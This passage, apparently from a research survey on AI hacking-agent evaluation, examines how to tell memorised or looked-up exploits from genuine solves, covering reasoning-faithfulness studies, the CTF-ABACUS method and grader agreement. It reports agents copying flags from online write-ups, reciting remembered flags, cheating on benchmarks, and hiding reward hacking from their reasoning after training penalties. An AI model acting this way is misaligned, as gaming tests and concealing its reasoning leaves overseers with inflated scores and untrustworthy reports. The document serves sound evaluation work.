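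| A derivation | The agent writes that the search query returns five columns, so its added instruction must return five too. | Whether the source code has five columns, and whether the conclusion follows | Construction, moderately |
| A statement of familiarity | The agent writes that it has seen this challenge before. | Nothing | Recall, weakly |

A named detail is strong evidence of recall for the same reason as an arbitrary table name in a first exploit, and it doesn't depend on the model describing itself accurately. A CVE ID that the task never mentioned is similar evidence, since its numbers are arbitrary. But a correct ID shows only that the model knew of the flaw. The model may have read the public description without ever seeing an exploit, so the reader can label locating the flaw as recall but should leave the payload's label open.

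A derivation shows that the agent had enough information to work out the step, but not that it found it that way. *LogitTrace* (2025), which looks for benchmark questions that models have memorised, gives an example in which the researchers cut a problem down to a few keywords. The model still produced the right answer and fully explained how to reach it, which the researchers take as a sign of direct recall. This is one chosen example, and a model might reconstruct a familiar kind of problem from its keywords, but it shows that a remembered answer can come with complete working.

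Statements of familiarity rank last as evidence of recall because competition tasks resemble one another, and a model can call a task familiar without recalling its solution. When DeepSeek V4 Pro called an InterCode task "well-known", the convincing evidence of recall was that it then gave the correct flag, which had not appeared in any output.

### A parameter the task never required

The clearest case that a developer has published involves coding rather than hacking. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 solved 31 bug-fixing tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a new parameter called edit_only, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. Django introduced the parameter in version 4.1, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included its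 name and the guess that it was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2".

OpenAI's conclusion that the model had information from Django's release notes seems right. A programmer might have come up with the name edit_only independently, but the name together with nearly the right version number is hard to explain as a guess. The remark is evidence that the model knew about the change, but not that it remembered the code. OpenAI published no reasoning for the other 30 tasks, so the only evidence for those is that the model passed tests it should have failed.

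A "maybe" in the agent's reasoning shouldn't count for much. In a separate test, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for 15 turns, trying to draw out remembered solutions. Given part of one task's description, GPT-5.2 offered what it called a "best-guess" version of the fix, and the added code matched the original. Hedging may be a poor guide to how accurate a model's memory is, so a reader should check the details however tentatively the model states them.

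These probes also showed that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. As with the flag-recall tests in *Reveree*, the probes did not show that the models did so in any particular run.

### Recall that the reasoning doesn't mention

Researchers have measured how often models mention the information that decided their answer, mostly by planting hints. *CRoS* (2026) gives a clear account of the scoring. The researchers choose questions that the model answers correctly, then add a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch. They then calculate

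acknowledgment rate = (switches where the reasoning admits the hint's influence) / (all switches).

They use open-ended questions so that the model is unlikely to land on the hinted answer by chance.

Studies differ widely on how often a model's reasoning reveals that it used a hint. According to a later researcher's summary, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), an early experiment on reasoning models, found that the reasoning revealed fewer than 20% of such cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 69.7% across 12 models, or 7,161 of 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The rate was 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The two studies don't establish a trend, because they tested different models and the scoring method also affects the rate. Under a second scoring method in *Lie to Me*, DeepSeek's rate rose to 97.6%,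 while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think's fell from 81.0% to 71.9%.

Hacking agents get most of their information from tools, which may make their reasoning even less reliable as evidence of what influenced them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with cues about what a user would prefer. When a cue arrived in a tool's output, every model was less likely to commit to it openly in its reasoning and more likely to follow it silently. The experiment used single responses with tool outputs written in advance, so the results may not hold for a long hacking run.

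The researchers also suggest that the models may have treated writing out their reasoning as optional, because following a cue took little thought. Results might differ on tasks that need many dependent steps. This offers little reassurance for detecting recall, because an agent that has to construct a difficult exploit probably needs to write out some of the work, but one that remembers the exploit doesn't.

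None of these experiments tested memorised exploits. They planted hints in the model's context, but a memory from training has no visible source, and the model may be unable to tell it from something it has just inferred. Models could therefore mention remembered exploits at a lower rate than any of these figures. Measuring that rate would require training a model on write-ups for a random half of a set of tasks, then counting how often its reasoning mentions those write-ups.

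### Claims of familiarity that are really guesses

The opposite error is easier to miss because an admission of recall sounds credible. Suppose an agent attacking a login page writes that it remembers this machine from a competition and that the password is "harvest2019". That password fails, so the agent tries a list of common passwords, and the ninth works. A reader who searched only for phrases such as "I remember" would classify this run as recall, although the agent got in by trying a list.

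A wrong detail doesn't prove that the agent was guessing, however. Like the four-column payload, "harvest2019" may have been right for an earlier release of the machine or for a similar one.

Experiments also suggest that a model can mention a factor more often without using it more often. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) altered models' internal activity during a run to make them acknowledge cues more often. In Gemma-3 12B, acknowledgment rose from 47% to 54%, while use of the cue barely changed, from 71% to 70%. The researchers point out that some of the new acknowledgments may describe a factor that played no part in the answer. Others may accurately report cues that the model previously used without mentioning, which is consistent with the drop in unmentioned use from 48% to 42%.

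*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared acknowledgment of a cue with a measure of the cue's causal influence inside the model. The correlation was almost zero (0.006), but there were only 30 cases, which the researchers had selected, and they say the result doesn't establish that the two are unrelated.

### Google's accidental penalty

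Training can change how much a model mentions without changing what it does. The best evidence comes from figures in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). They describe a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut that the task's designers didn't intend.

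During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Judging the model by the hacking terms alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that it was cheating much less. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

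A grader that penalises cheating could easily penalise a remark such as "I know this challenge from a write-up". The model would then probably make fewer such remarks, whether or not it relied on its memory any less. However, shortcuts aren't the same as remembered exploits, and Google didn't measure whether the model mentioned its memories less often.

This makes it hazardous to compare models by stated recall, the share of successful runs in which the reasoning says the model remembered something. Let *r* be the true share of runs with recall, *m* the chance that the reasoning mentions recall when it happened, and *f* the chance that it claims recall when none happened. Then

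stated recall = *rm* + (1 − *r*)*f*.

Suppose two models each rely on recall in 50 of 100 successful runs and never claim it falsely. If the first fails to mention recall in 11.2% of those 50 runs and the second in 36.4%, a reader will count about 44 runs in which the first mentions it and 32 in which the second does. With the highest and lowest rates in *Lie to Me*, the counts would be 45 and 20. The model with the lower count would then seem to rely on recall less than half as often as the other, although both rely on it equally often. These rates come from other experiments and only illustrate the problem. A real comparison would need *m* and *f* for both models, and no one has published them for hacking tasks.

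According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that it had accidentally exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning traces to the reward function, the part of training that scores a model's behaviour. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The reward didn't necessarily favour silence about anything in particular, and the effect on whether these models say they are recalling an exploit is unknown. But the exposure is a reason not to assume that their traces are as candid as those of a model trained without it.

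### Checking whether the reasoning fits the action

A reader can check whether an agent's stated reasoning leads to what it did, even without knowing whether that reasoning is honest. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) separates faithfulness from consistency. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and testing this requires an experiment, such as adding a hint and seeing what changes. Reasoning is consistent if the answer follows from it, which a reader can judge from a finished transcript.

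Santano built a scanner that uses a language model to sort inconsistent transcripts into six types. It first sets aside any transcript without an answer, then checks the types in the order below and assigns the first that fits. This order is meant to keep the model from defaulting to the more familiar types. Santano didn't test the scanner on hacking tasks, so the examples are invented.

| Type | What the scanner looks for | How it might appear in a hacking run |
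|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | Text that doesn't engage with the question | The agent restates the task and sends a complete payload. |
| Contradictory reasoning | Arguments for incompatible directions | The agent argues that the site filters the search term and that it doesn't. |
| Apparent confusion | Incoherent text that reaches no conclusion | The agent writes fragments about cookies, columns and file names. |
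| Reasoning reversal | A conclusion that points one way and an answer that goes another | The agent counts five columns and sends a payload with four. |
| Reasoning abandonment | Specific considerations that the answer ignores | The agent notes that the server deletes quotation marks and sends a payload full of them. |
| Perfunctory reasoning | Reasoning too thin to have produced such a specific answer | The agent writes "try the search page" and names the right table in its first payload. |

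If none fits, the transcript is consistent. Weighing several options before choosing one isn't an inconsistency, nor is a short answer that follows from long reasoning.

The scanner's instructions forbid claims about the model's internal processes, which is the right restriction for recall. The four-column payload and the unexplained table name are both consistent with a remembered exploit, but a careless agent could miscount, and an agent could work out the table name without writing down how. The scanner can point a reader to these steps, and the reader then has to look for the source of the detail. The definition of perfunctory reasoning is hard to apply under this restriction, because deciding that a text is too thin to have "produced" an answer comes close to judging what did.

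Santano found inconsistency rates from 0% to 26% across three models and several safety tests. The 26% came from Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions about stages of a model's development, and most of those cases involved perfunctory reasoning. Google supplies only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, which may explain some of them. The scanner also missed some of the inconsistencies Santano planted to test it, including every contradictory example. Even a perfect scanner would miss a convincing derivation written to justify a remembered answer, because that reasoning can be entirely consistent with the answer.

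### A rule for using reasoning text

A reader can use the agent's reasoning to label a step as recalled or constructed when something outside the reasoning confirms it. Recall is confirmed if the agent used a correct detail too arbitrary to guess, such as pantry_memos, before any instruction or output supplied it. Construction is confirmed if the reader can redo the derivation from what the target returned and no published solution could have supplied the result. For example, if the evaluator had added two columns to Larder's query for this run, and the agent counted seven and sent a payload with seven, that step would count as constructed.

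Weaker evidence only raises suspicion. If the agent remarks that the task looks familiar, gives a partly correct version number, or offers little reasoning before a very specific payload, the reader should check the published exploits and the earlier outputs. If neither explains where the detail came from, the label should stay "unknown".

A reader can't rule out recall just because the agent's reasoning doesn't mention it. Suppose the chance of recall is 20% before the reader opens the trace, and the agent never claims recall falsely. If the agent mentioned recall as often as the most open model in *Lie to Me* mentioned hints, finding no mention would lower the chance to about 2%. At the least open model's rate, the chance would fall only to 13%. The true rate for remembered exploits is unknown, so a reader can't tell which figure is closer, or whether the lack of a mention should lower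 the chance at all.

Sometimes a transcript doesn't mention recall because of how the test was set up. The instructions may discourage mentioning prior knowledge, as one of ExploitBench's opening messages does. Santano had to drop GPT-5.4 from the study because its transcripts contained no reasoning. The software hadn't set a reasoning level, and GPT-5.4's default was none.

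## Classifying a whole run by where the flag came from

Readers need little of the agent's reasoning to tell whether an attack on the target came before the flag. CTF-ABACUS, a classification method that Milner and colleagues published in August 2026, centres on this question. It turns each transcript into an ordered list of actions and outputs, finds the step where the agent first exploited the target and the step where the flag first appeared, and compares the two. It then labels the run's flag provenance, meaning where the submitted flag came from.

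### From transcript to label

CTF-ABACUS first combines the run into a single chronological record, because several copies of a model share the work. The agents use the scaffold from *D-CIPHER* (2025), in which a planner sets the strategy and delegates tasks to executors, which run the commands. Each executor starts with an empty history and returns only a summary, so a flag can appear in the planner's record with no command to explain it. CTF-ABACUS therefore inserts each executor's steps at the point where the planner delegated the task. A step consists of an action and its output. The method removes delegations and similar control messages because they don't act on a target. It keeps reasoning messages, though they don't count as steps, because a flag may first appear there.

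A language model acting as judge then gives each step two labels. The first is a phase from the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, a guide for people who test systems by attacking them. The phases run from pre-engagement through intelligence gathering, vulnerability analysis, exploitation and post-exploitation to reporting. The second is a technique from a standard catalogue for that kind of task, such as the OWASP testing guide for websites. When nothing in the catalogue fits, the method proposes a new technique, which a person checks before it is added.

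The next step is to find the events that decide the label. A program can read the flag's first appearance, its source and the first submission directly from the transcript. Finding the exploitation act, the first step that actually exploits the target, takes judgement. Milner and colleagues had no reference solutions, so the judge accepts any route to the flag as long as the act belongs to the vulnerability analysis phase or a later one. The judge also considers the agent's reasoning and ignores test flags, flags in the scaffold's own files and flags the model only remembered.

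Suppose a cinema website sends users a code when they forget their password. It calculates the code from the time of the request, so anyone who knows the formula can work out the administrator's code. The agent has the site's source code, and the flag is in the administrator's notes. After flattening, the run looks like this.

| Step | Action | Output | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the home page | A login form and a password-reset page | Intelligence gathering |
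| 2 | Prints the source code | The code, including a placeholder flag for testing | Intelligence gathering |
| 3 | Requests two codes for its own account and compares them with the clock | Both codes fit the formula | Vulnerability analysis |
| 4 | Sends a calculated code for the administrator | A message that the code has expired | Exploitation |
| 5 | Recalculates the code and sends it | The site accepts a new password | Exploitation |
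| 6 | Logs in and opens the notes | The real flag | Post-exploitation |

Step 5 is the exploitation act. Step 3 is in a late enough phase but only tests a theory, and the attack in step 4 failed. The placeholder in step 2 doesn't count as the flag, so the flag first appears in step 6. It therefore came from the target after an exploitation act, which makes the run a genuine solve. Small changes to the run would produce the other labels.

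| Label | Rule | A version of the cinema run that would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine-solve | The flag comes from the target after an exploitation act. | The run above |
| Undemonstrated exploit | The flag comes from the target, but no exploitation act precedes it. | The real flag is in a comment on the home page, and the agent reads it there. |
| Looked-up | The flag comes from an outside source. | The agent finds a write-up online and copies the flag. |
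| Agent-reasoning | The flag appears only in the model's reasoning. | The agent writes down the flag without having logged in. |
| Unsolved | No flag appears. | The agent never gets past the expired codes. |

Human reviewers replace the provisional label "agent-reasoning" with "recalled" if the flag came from training, "derived" if the model calculated it, "leaked" if it came from the run's context, or with "guessed" or "unclear".

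### What the method found in 1,056 recovered flags

Milner and colleagues ran six models on 240 challenges. Three came from American developers (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM 5.2). The challenges came from InterCode-CTF, Cybench, the lightweight benchmark CTFTiny, and a set from Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking exercises. Almost every model attempted every challenge once, for 1,435 runs in all. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each labelled all the runs. The team used judges from two developers because a judge might favour models from its own developer. The results below use Claude's labels.

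The team excluded 47 unusable runs. In the remaining runs, the agents recovered 1,056 flags. Some of the counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages and totals.

| Where the flag came from | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The target, after an attack (execution-backed) | 770 | 72.9% |
| A calculation in the model's reasoning, confirmed by reviewers | 115 | 10.9% |
| The target, without an attack | 151 | 14.3% |
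| Memory | 9 | 0.9% |
| An outside source | 8 | 0.8% |
| A leak, a guess or an unclear source | 3 | 0.3% |

Milner and colleagues call the last four rows, which make up 16.2% of the flags, unsupported. They keep derivations separate because a model that decrypts a message in its reasoning may have solved the task as its author intended. This distinction matters for robust_cbc and rev-76, whose flags all six models recovered without attacking anything. The first challenge exposed its flag, while reviewers confirmed that the models had worked out the flag for the second.

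Exposed flags were nearly nine times as common as recalled and looked-up flags combined. But the count of nine recalled flags may be too low, because reviewers had to tell remembered flags from calculated ones, and a model can write out full working for an answer it already knows. Milner and colleagues don't report how often reviewers agreed on the 127 flags that first appeared in reasoning.

### Differences between benchmarks, and a new ranking

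The four benchmarks differ much more than the six models do. The figures here are medians over the models.

| Benchmark | Runs that recovered a flag | Recovered flags that were execution-backed | Runs that reached the exploitation phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% | 88% |
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% | 91% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% | 70% |

On Cybench, 31.0% of the recovered flags were unsupported, compared with 8.6% on CTFTiny. Broken connections raise the unsupported share, because an agent that can't connect to its target can only get the flag some other way. At least one Cybench run had this problem, and the published results don't include the total. The difference is therefore not enough to conclude that agents take more shortcuts when tasks are hard.

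InterCode-CTF probably has a different problem, because the intended solution to an introductory challenge may be to open a file and read the flag, which looks the same in a transcript as finding an exposed answer by accident. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that a real exploit can look like a shortcut on trivial tasks, and that even a human reviewer can't always tell which it is.

If only execution-backed flags count, the models' scores fall by 17.4 to 22.6. The paper gives these figures as percentages, but they seem to be percentage points, because losing 286 of 1,056 flags over about 1,400 runs lowers the average score by about 20 points. The average loss was 11.4 on CTFTiny and 29.8 on InterCode-CTF.

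The order of the models also changes, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between the old and new orders (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). The correlation ranges from −0.06 on Hack The Box to 0.88 on Cybench. But the models' overall losses differ by at most 5.2 points, so only models that originally scored within 5.2 points of each other could swap places. Some of those gaps could be chance, because with one attempt at each of 240 challenges, a model's score has a standard error of nearly three points.

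Milner and colleagues also measured how much of the variation between runs each factor explained. The benchmark explained 3.7%, about seventeen times what chance would produce, while the model explained 0.2%, less than chance. They therefore recommend treating the lower scores as a correction for each benchmark, not as a penalty for particular models. For the same reason, the new ranking is weak evidence about which model relies most on shortcuts.

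Deleting a few bad challenges won't solve the problem, either. Agents recovered at least one flag on 196 challenges. Every recovery was execution-backed on 46.4% of these, and none was on 13.3%. The models differed on the remaining 40.3%, and crediting derivations reduces that share only to 33.2%. Only five challenges exposed their flag to all six models.

### Why simple detectors failed

Labelling every step takes a lot of work, so the team tested easier methods. One was a detector that found the command that first produced the flag and used keywords to decide whether the flag came from a shortcut. It classified 29.0% of the unsupported recoveries and 28.2% of the execution-backed ones as shortcuts, so it hardly separated the two groups.

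The detector's F1 score was 0.28. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flagged runs that really are shortcuts, with sensitivity *S*, the share of shortcuts that the detector flags. (Statisticians often call *S* "recall", which has nothing to do with a model's memory.) The formula is

F1 = 2*PS* / (*P* + *S*),

and the result lies between 0 and 1. The published figures fit 83 correct flags, 217 false alarms and 203 misses, provided that the 115 derivations count among the runs the detector should catch. Precision is then 83/300, or 28%, and sensitivity is 83/286, or 29%. By the same count, a detector that flagged every run would score 0.43.

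Keyword searches can't reliably classify a run because the same command can be analysis or a shortcut. For example, the program `strings` prints the readable text inside a compiled file. Running it is a normal first step in studying an unfamiliar program, but it also reveals the flag if the challenge's author left it in plain text. A reader has to check the output and the surrounding steps to tell which happened.

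The team also tested how well summaries of whole runs, such as the mix of tools the agent used, separate execution-backed runs from unsupported ones. They measured this by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen run of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The tool summaries scored between 0.491 and 0.586, and the best single feature reached 0.617. Whether a run reached the exploitation phase separates the groups better, as 88.7% of execution-backed runs reached it and 41.6% of unsupported ones did. But that test is partly circular because the verdict itself depends on finding an exploit.

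A feature with a low AUC can still be useful when it is present. The judge labelled at least one step as reporting, the standard's final phase, in 24.8% of unsupported runs but only 1.8% of execution-backed ones. The difference also appeared in 16 of 20 untied comparisons within the same challenge, so the mix of challenges doesn't fully explain it. Based on these figures, a run with a reporting step has roughly a 75 to 84% chance of lacking a demonstrated attack, depending on whether derivations count, so it is worth reading closely. The absence of a reporting step means little, because three quarters of unsupported runs don't have one either.

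Keyword rules can likewise serve as a first pass. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) audited 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks. Their rules flagged anything suspicious, a model judge reviewed the hits in context, and a person settled the remaining disputes. In many of the hits, the agent had sent the target a command to read a flag file as part of a legitimate exploit. The rules were still useful because the judge alone tended to miss cheating deep inside transcripts of more than 100 messages.

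### Two runs that never reached the target

Both case studies that Milner and colleagues present begin with a network failure. In the InterCode run on msc_7, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it needed and then produced the flag of what it called a "well-known" challenge. CTF-ABACUS finds that the flag first appears in the reasoning, with no exploitation act before it, so the run's provisional label is "agent-reasoning". A reviewer would presumably change this to "recalled".

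The other run is Claude Opus 4.8's attempt at back_to_the_past, a web challenge from Cybench. The agent repeatedly failed to find the target's address, and its search of the local network found no challenge service. The agent could still reach the public internet, so it retrieved a write-up from the competition organisers' GitHub repository. According to the write-up, the website exposes its own version history, and a solver should download that history, restore an earlier version and read the flag file. The write-up also contained the flag. The agent had learned the whole attack without carrying out any of it, so the right label is "looked-up".

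A conventional grader counts both runs as solved. But neither is good evidence that the model prefers shortcuts, because both agents tried the intended route first and couldn't follow it. An evaluator measuring how often agents choose a shortcut should count runs with unreachable targets separately.

### How far the human check goes

Security researchers judged 92 of the runs again without seeing the method's verdict or the events it had marked. They agreed with 93.5% of the genuine-solve labels and 86.7% of the undemonstrated-exploit labels. Those percentages fit 72 of 77 runs and 13 of 15 runs, and samples of 77 and 15 would be a tenth of the runs with each label.

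This reasonably supports the overall result. The five disputed genuine solves would correspond to about 50 of the 770, and the two disputed undemonstrated exploits to about 20 of the 151. If every disputed run belonged under the other label, the execution-backed share would fall from 72.9% to 70.1%.

The label on any single undemonstrated exploit is less certain, because 15 cases is a very small sample. Benkraouda and colleagues also had 13 agreements out of 15 in one part of their own human check, with a 95% interval of 62.1% to 96.3%. Unlike Cohen's kappa, the raw percentages don't subtract the agreement expected by chance.

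A separate audit scored how well the phase, technique and flag labels fitted each transcript, and the average was 98.3 out of 100. The audit was automatic and "family-matched", which seems to mean that a model from the judge's family did the scoring, and such a model could easily make the same mistakes as the judge.

### A memorised exploit still counts as a genuine solve

None of these checks covers how the agent knew what to do. CTF-ABACUS checks whether an attack came before the flag, so a memorised attack passes as easily as an original one. In the replay run on Larder, the invented recipe site, the agent's first request contained a published payload and the response included the flag. CTF-ABACUS would classify that run as a genuine solve, because it disregards remembered flags but has no rule for remembered exploits.

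Exploits that the agent looked up can pass in the same way. If the back_to_the_past website had been reachable, Claude Opus 4.8 could have followed the write-up and got the flag from the target. The run would then have counted as a genuine solve, although the agent would have done hardly any more of the work itself.

This may partly explain why the method found only eight lookups. Kouremetis and colleagues found signs of cheating in 78 of 210 successful runs (37.1%) when they didn't tell agents not to cheat. Nearly all the cheating they recorded in that condition involved web searches. Their agents had dedicated search tools, which would raise the rate. They also counted any successful run that contained a cheating attempt, even if the flag later came from a real attack, whereas CTF-ABACUS would label that run by the flag's source.

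The nine recalled flags therefore don't measure how often agents recalled exploits. Runs with recalled exploits would be among the 770 execution-backed ones, and the published labels can't show how many. For the same reason, the finding that exposure was far more common than recall and lookup applies only to flags.

Milner and colleagues ask whether the recorded actions support the submitted flag, and their method answers that fairly well. Among flags taken from a target, 72.9% is closer to an upper limit on the share that agents earned without prior knowledge. Readers could mistake it for the actual share because Milner and colleagues also write that the method separates exploitation from memorisation.

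Comparing runs with expert solutions wouldn't fix this on its own. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025), several of the same researchers introduced CTFJudge, which makes this comparison. In one case study, a run that matched the expert solution perfectly gets a high score, but an agent that had memorised the expert's write-up would score just as well.

The missing information is where the attack came from. It needs its own label, which could be called exploit origin, alongside the existing label for where the flag came from. The present rules classify all the runs below as genuine solves.

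| Run | Exploit origin |
|---|---|
| The agent works out the cinema website's formula from its source code. | Constructed |
| The agent fixes a remembered Larder payload after a column error. | Adapted |
| The agent sends the published Larder payload from memory. | Recalled |
| The agent reads a write-up online and repeats its attack on the target. | Looked up |
| The instructions describe the attack, and the agent carries it out. | Supplied |
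| The agent sends a correct payload, and nothing shows where its details came from. | Unknown |

CTF-ABACUS already covers part of what this label requires by putting the steps of a run in order and marking the exploitation act. An evaluator could then trace each target-specific detail in that act to its first appearance, as when comparing a payload with a published exploit. The evaluator would also have to rule out a published solution as the source before labeling the run "constructed". Many runs on public challenges would therefore be labeled "unknown", which would still be more informative than counting them all as genuine.

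Other audits record several facts about a run separately. The judge in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) has separate fields for the shortcut a benchmark made available, what the agent did with it, and whether the score is misleading. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used a separate label for memory. Three model judges decided whether a coding agent had used code from the web, leftover version history, memory or some other hidden source. The memory label applied only if the agent acted on remembered code, so speculating about the official fix didn't count. People agreed with the judges on 87.8% of attempts to use hidden information and 82.3% of successes, but those figures combine all four sources.

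The same experiment suggests that a memory label is hard to apply. On 300 bug-fixing tasks, with the network off and future changes removed from the version history, the judges found that the three agents had successfully used hidden information in 24 to 34% of runs. Much of this was probably memory, since little else was available. When Ludwig and colleagues told the agents to work independently and not to use memorised solutions, the figure fell to between 4 and 9%. Yet two agents solved about two percentage points more of the tasks than before, and the third solved almost exactly as many. The agents may not have needed the hidden information. Or they may have kept using what they remembered but stopped showing signs of it, in which case the instruction made the label less accurate without reducing recall.

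## How reliable human and automated graders are

Two graders, whether people or models, can give a run the same label and both be wrong. When they label an exploit's origin, evaluators can usually measure only how often they agree, not how often they are right, because a finished transcript contains no confirmed record of what the model remembered. Agreement is still useful to measure, since graders who often disagree can't all be right, but a single percentage can make it look much better than it is.

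### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two readers each label the same 100 invented transcripts.

| | Reader B: constructed | Reader B: recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: constructed | 88 | 5 |
| Reader A: recalled | 5 | 2 |

The readers agree on 90 of the 100 runs. But each of them chose "constructed" 93 times, so they would often agree even if they handed out their labels at random. Both would choose "constructed" in 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of runs and "recalled" in 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5%, which makes 87% in total. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement *p<sub>o</sub>* with this chance agreement *p<sub>e</sub>*:

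κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*) = (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By a common convention, values from 0.40 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.60 as substantial. The low kappa here matters because the two readers would give an evaluator quite different lists of recalled runs. At least one reader chose "recalled" for 12 runs, but both chose it for only two of them.

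If both readers had used each label half the time, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappas from sets with different mixes of labels are therefore hard to compare, so it helps if evaluators publish the whole table of both readers' labels.

Kappa measures agreement, so it rises as much when readers make the same mistake as when they are both right. Suppose an agent writes out a convincing derivation and then sends a remembered payload to Larder, an invented recipe site. Two readers who trust the derivation will both label the exploit "constructed", and adding a third who also trusts it won't correct the mistake. A majority vote among three readers who are each right 80% of the time is right about 90% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if they all make the same errors.

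### When almost no flag is recalled

When recall is rare, even an accurate grader can be wrong most of the time when it labels a flag "recalled". Milner and colleagues counted nine recalled flags among the 1,056 that their agents recovered. If that count is correct, a grader with 90% sensitivity (the share of recalled flags it labels "recalled") and 95% specificity (the share of other flags it does not label "recalled") would label about eight of the nine correctly, but it would also mislabel about 52 of the other 1,047 as recalled.

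| | Recalled flags | Other flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader chooses "recalled" | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Grader chooses another label | 1 | 995 | 996 |
| Total | 9 | 1,047 | 1,056 |

Only about 13% of the grader's "recalled" labels are right. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but a grader that never chose "recalled" would reach 99%.

Counting the labels would also overstate the amount of recall nearly sevenfold. An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can correct the count:

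true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the right error rates, the formula recovers the nine flags. But if the true specificity is 95% and the evaluator believes it is 96%, the corrected count is 21. If they believe it is 94%, the count is negative. A validation set of 100 runs without recall is too small to distinguish these values. If the grader classified 95 of those runs correctly, the 95% interval for its specificity would run from about 89% to 98%.

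Giving the grader fewer runs to judge helps more than correcting its totals. A program can find the 127 flags that first appeared in the model's reasoning, and these included all nine recalled flags. If the grader judged only those 127, about 58% of its "recalled" labels would be correct, assuming its error rates stayed the same on what are probably harder cases.

Recalled exploits may be much more common than recalled flags. If 200 of the 770 execution-backed flags came from remembered exploits, 86% of the grader's "recalled" labels on that group would be right. Nobody knows the true number, so an evaluator can't use the grader's error rates alone to work out how far to trust a label.

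### What graders of hacking transcripts agree on

The published human checks of hacking transcripts mostly concern labels that are easier to judge than whether an exploit was recalled or worked out during the task. For CTF-ABACUS, human reviewers judged where the flag came from, and to validate ExploitGym's judge, they decided which flaw an exploit used. Ludwig and colleagues' figures for coding tasks combine memory with three other sources. None of these figures measures agreement on recall versus construction itself. The results of DeepRed, PentestJudge and CTFJudge, three systems for grading hacking runs, don't measure it either, but they do show how well graders handle this kind of material.

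*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* presents DeepRed, a benchmark of ten CTF challenges that each run as a complete virtual machine. The team turned a public write-up of each challenge into a list of checkpoints, such as recovering a password or gaining a command shell. Four people graded 60 transcripts, with two graders for each transcript. Their agreement was 0.78 by mean pairwise kappa and 0.819 by Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle more than two graders. Grading a transcript often took several hours at first, but later took less than an hour.

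That is good agreement, but the task makes it easier to reach because each challenge has a single solution path. A reader who finds where the agent stopped can fill in most of the remaining checkpoints. A reader can't infer the origin of each step in an exploit this way, because an agent can recall the first step, work out the second and recall the third.

The DeepRed team also automated the grading. One model summarised each transcript, and another judged the checkpoints from the summary. The table gives the mean kappa between the automatic and human labels.

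| Model that wrote the summaries | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Judged by GPT-4.1 Nano | Judged by Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.26 | −0.31 | −0.11 | −0.33 |

Grok 4.1 Fast was nearly the best judge when it worked from Gemini's summaries, but every judge that used Grok's summaries had a kappa below zero. The team explains that weak summaries can erase or distort technical evidence before the judge sees it. But lost evidence alone would tend to push kappa towards zero, and a kappa of −0.33 means the labels tended to contradict the human ones. Distortion or a fault in the pipeline seems more likely.

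Summaries are an even greater risk when grading for recalled exploits. "The agent read the administrator notes through SQL injection" is a good summary for grading a checkpoint, but it omits that the agent used the correct table name before opening the database definition, which may be the only evidence of recall in the run.

In *PentestJudge*, Caldwell and Harley (2025) gave the judge tools for reading the agent's states and tool calls instead of a fixed summary. They broke the assessment of a penetration test into a tree of smaller criteria, ending in yes-or-no questions. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human experts. If its precision and sensitivity were equal, about one in six of its positive answers would be wrong, and it would miss about one in six of the cases it should find.

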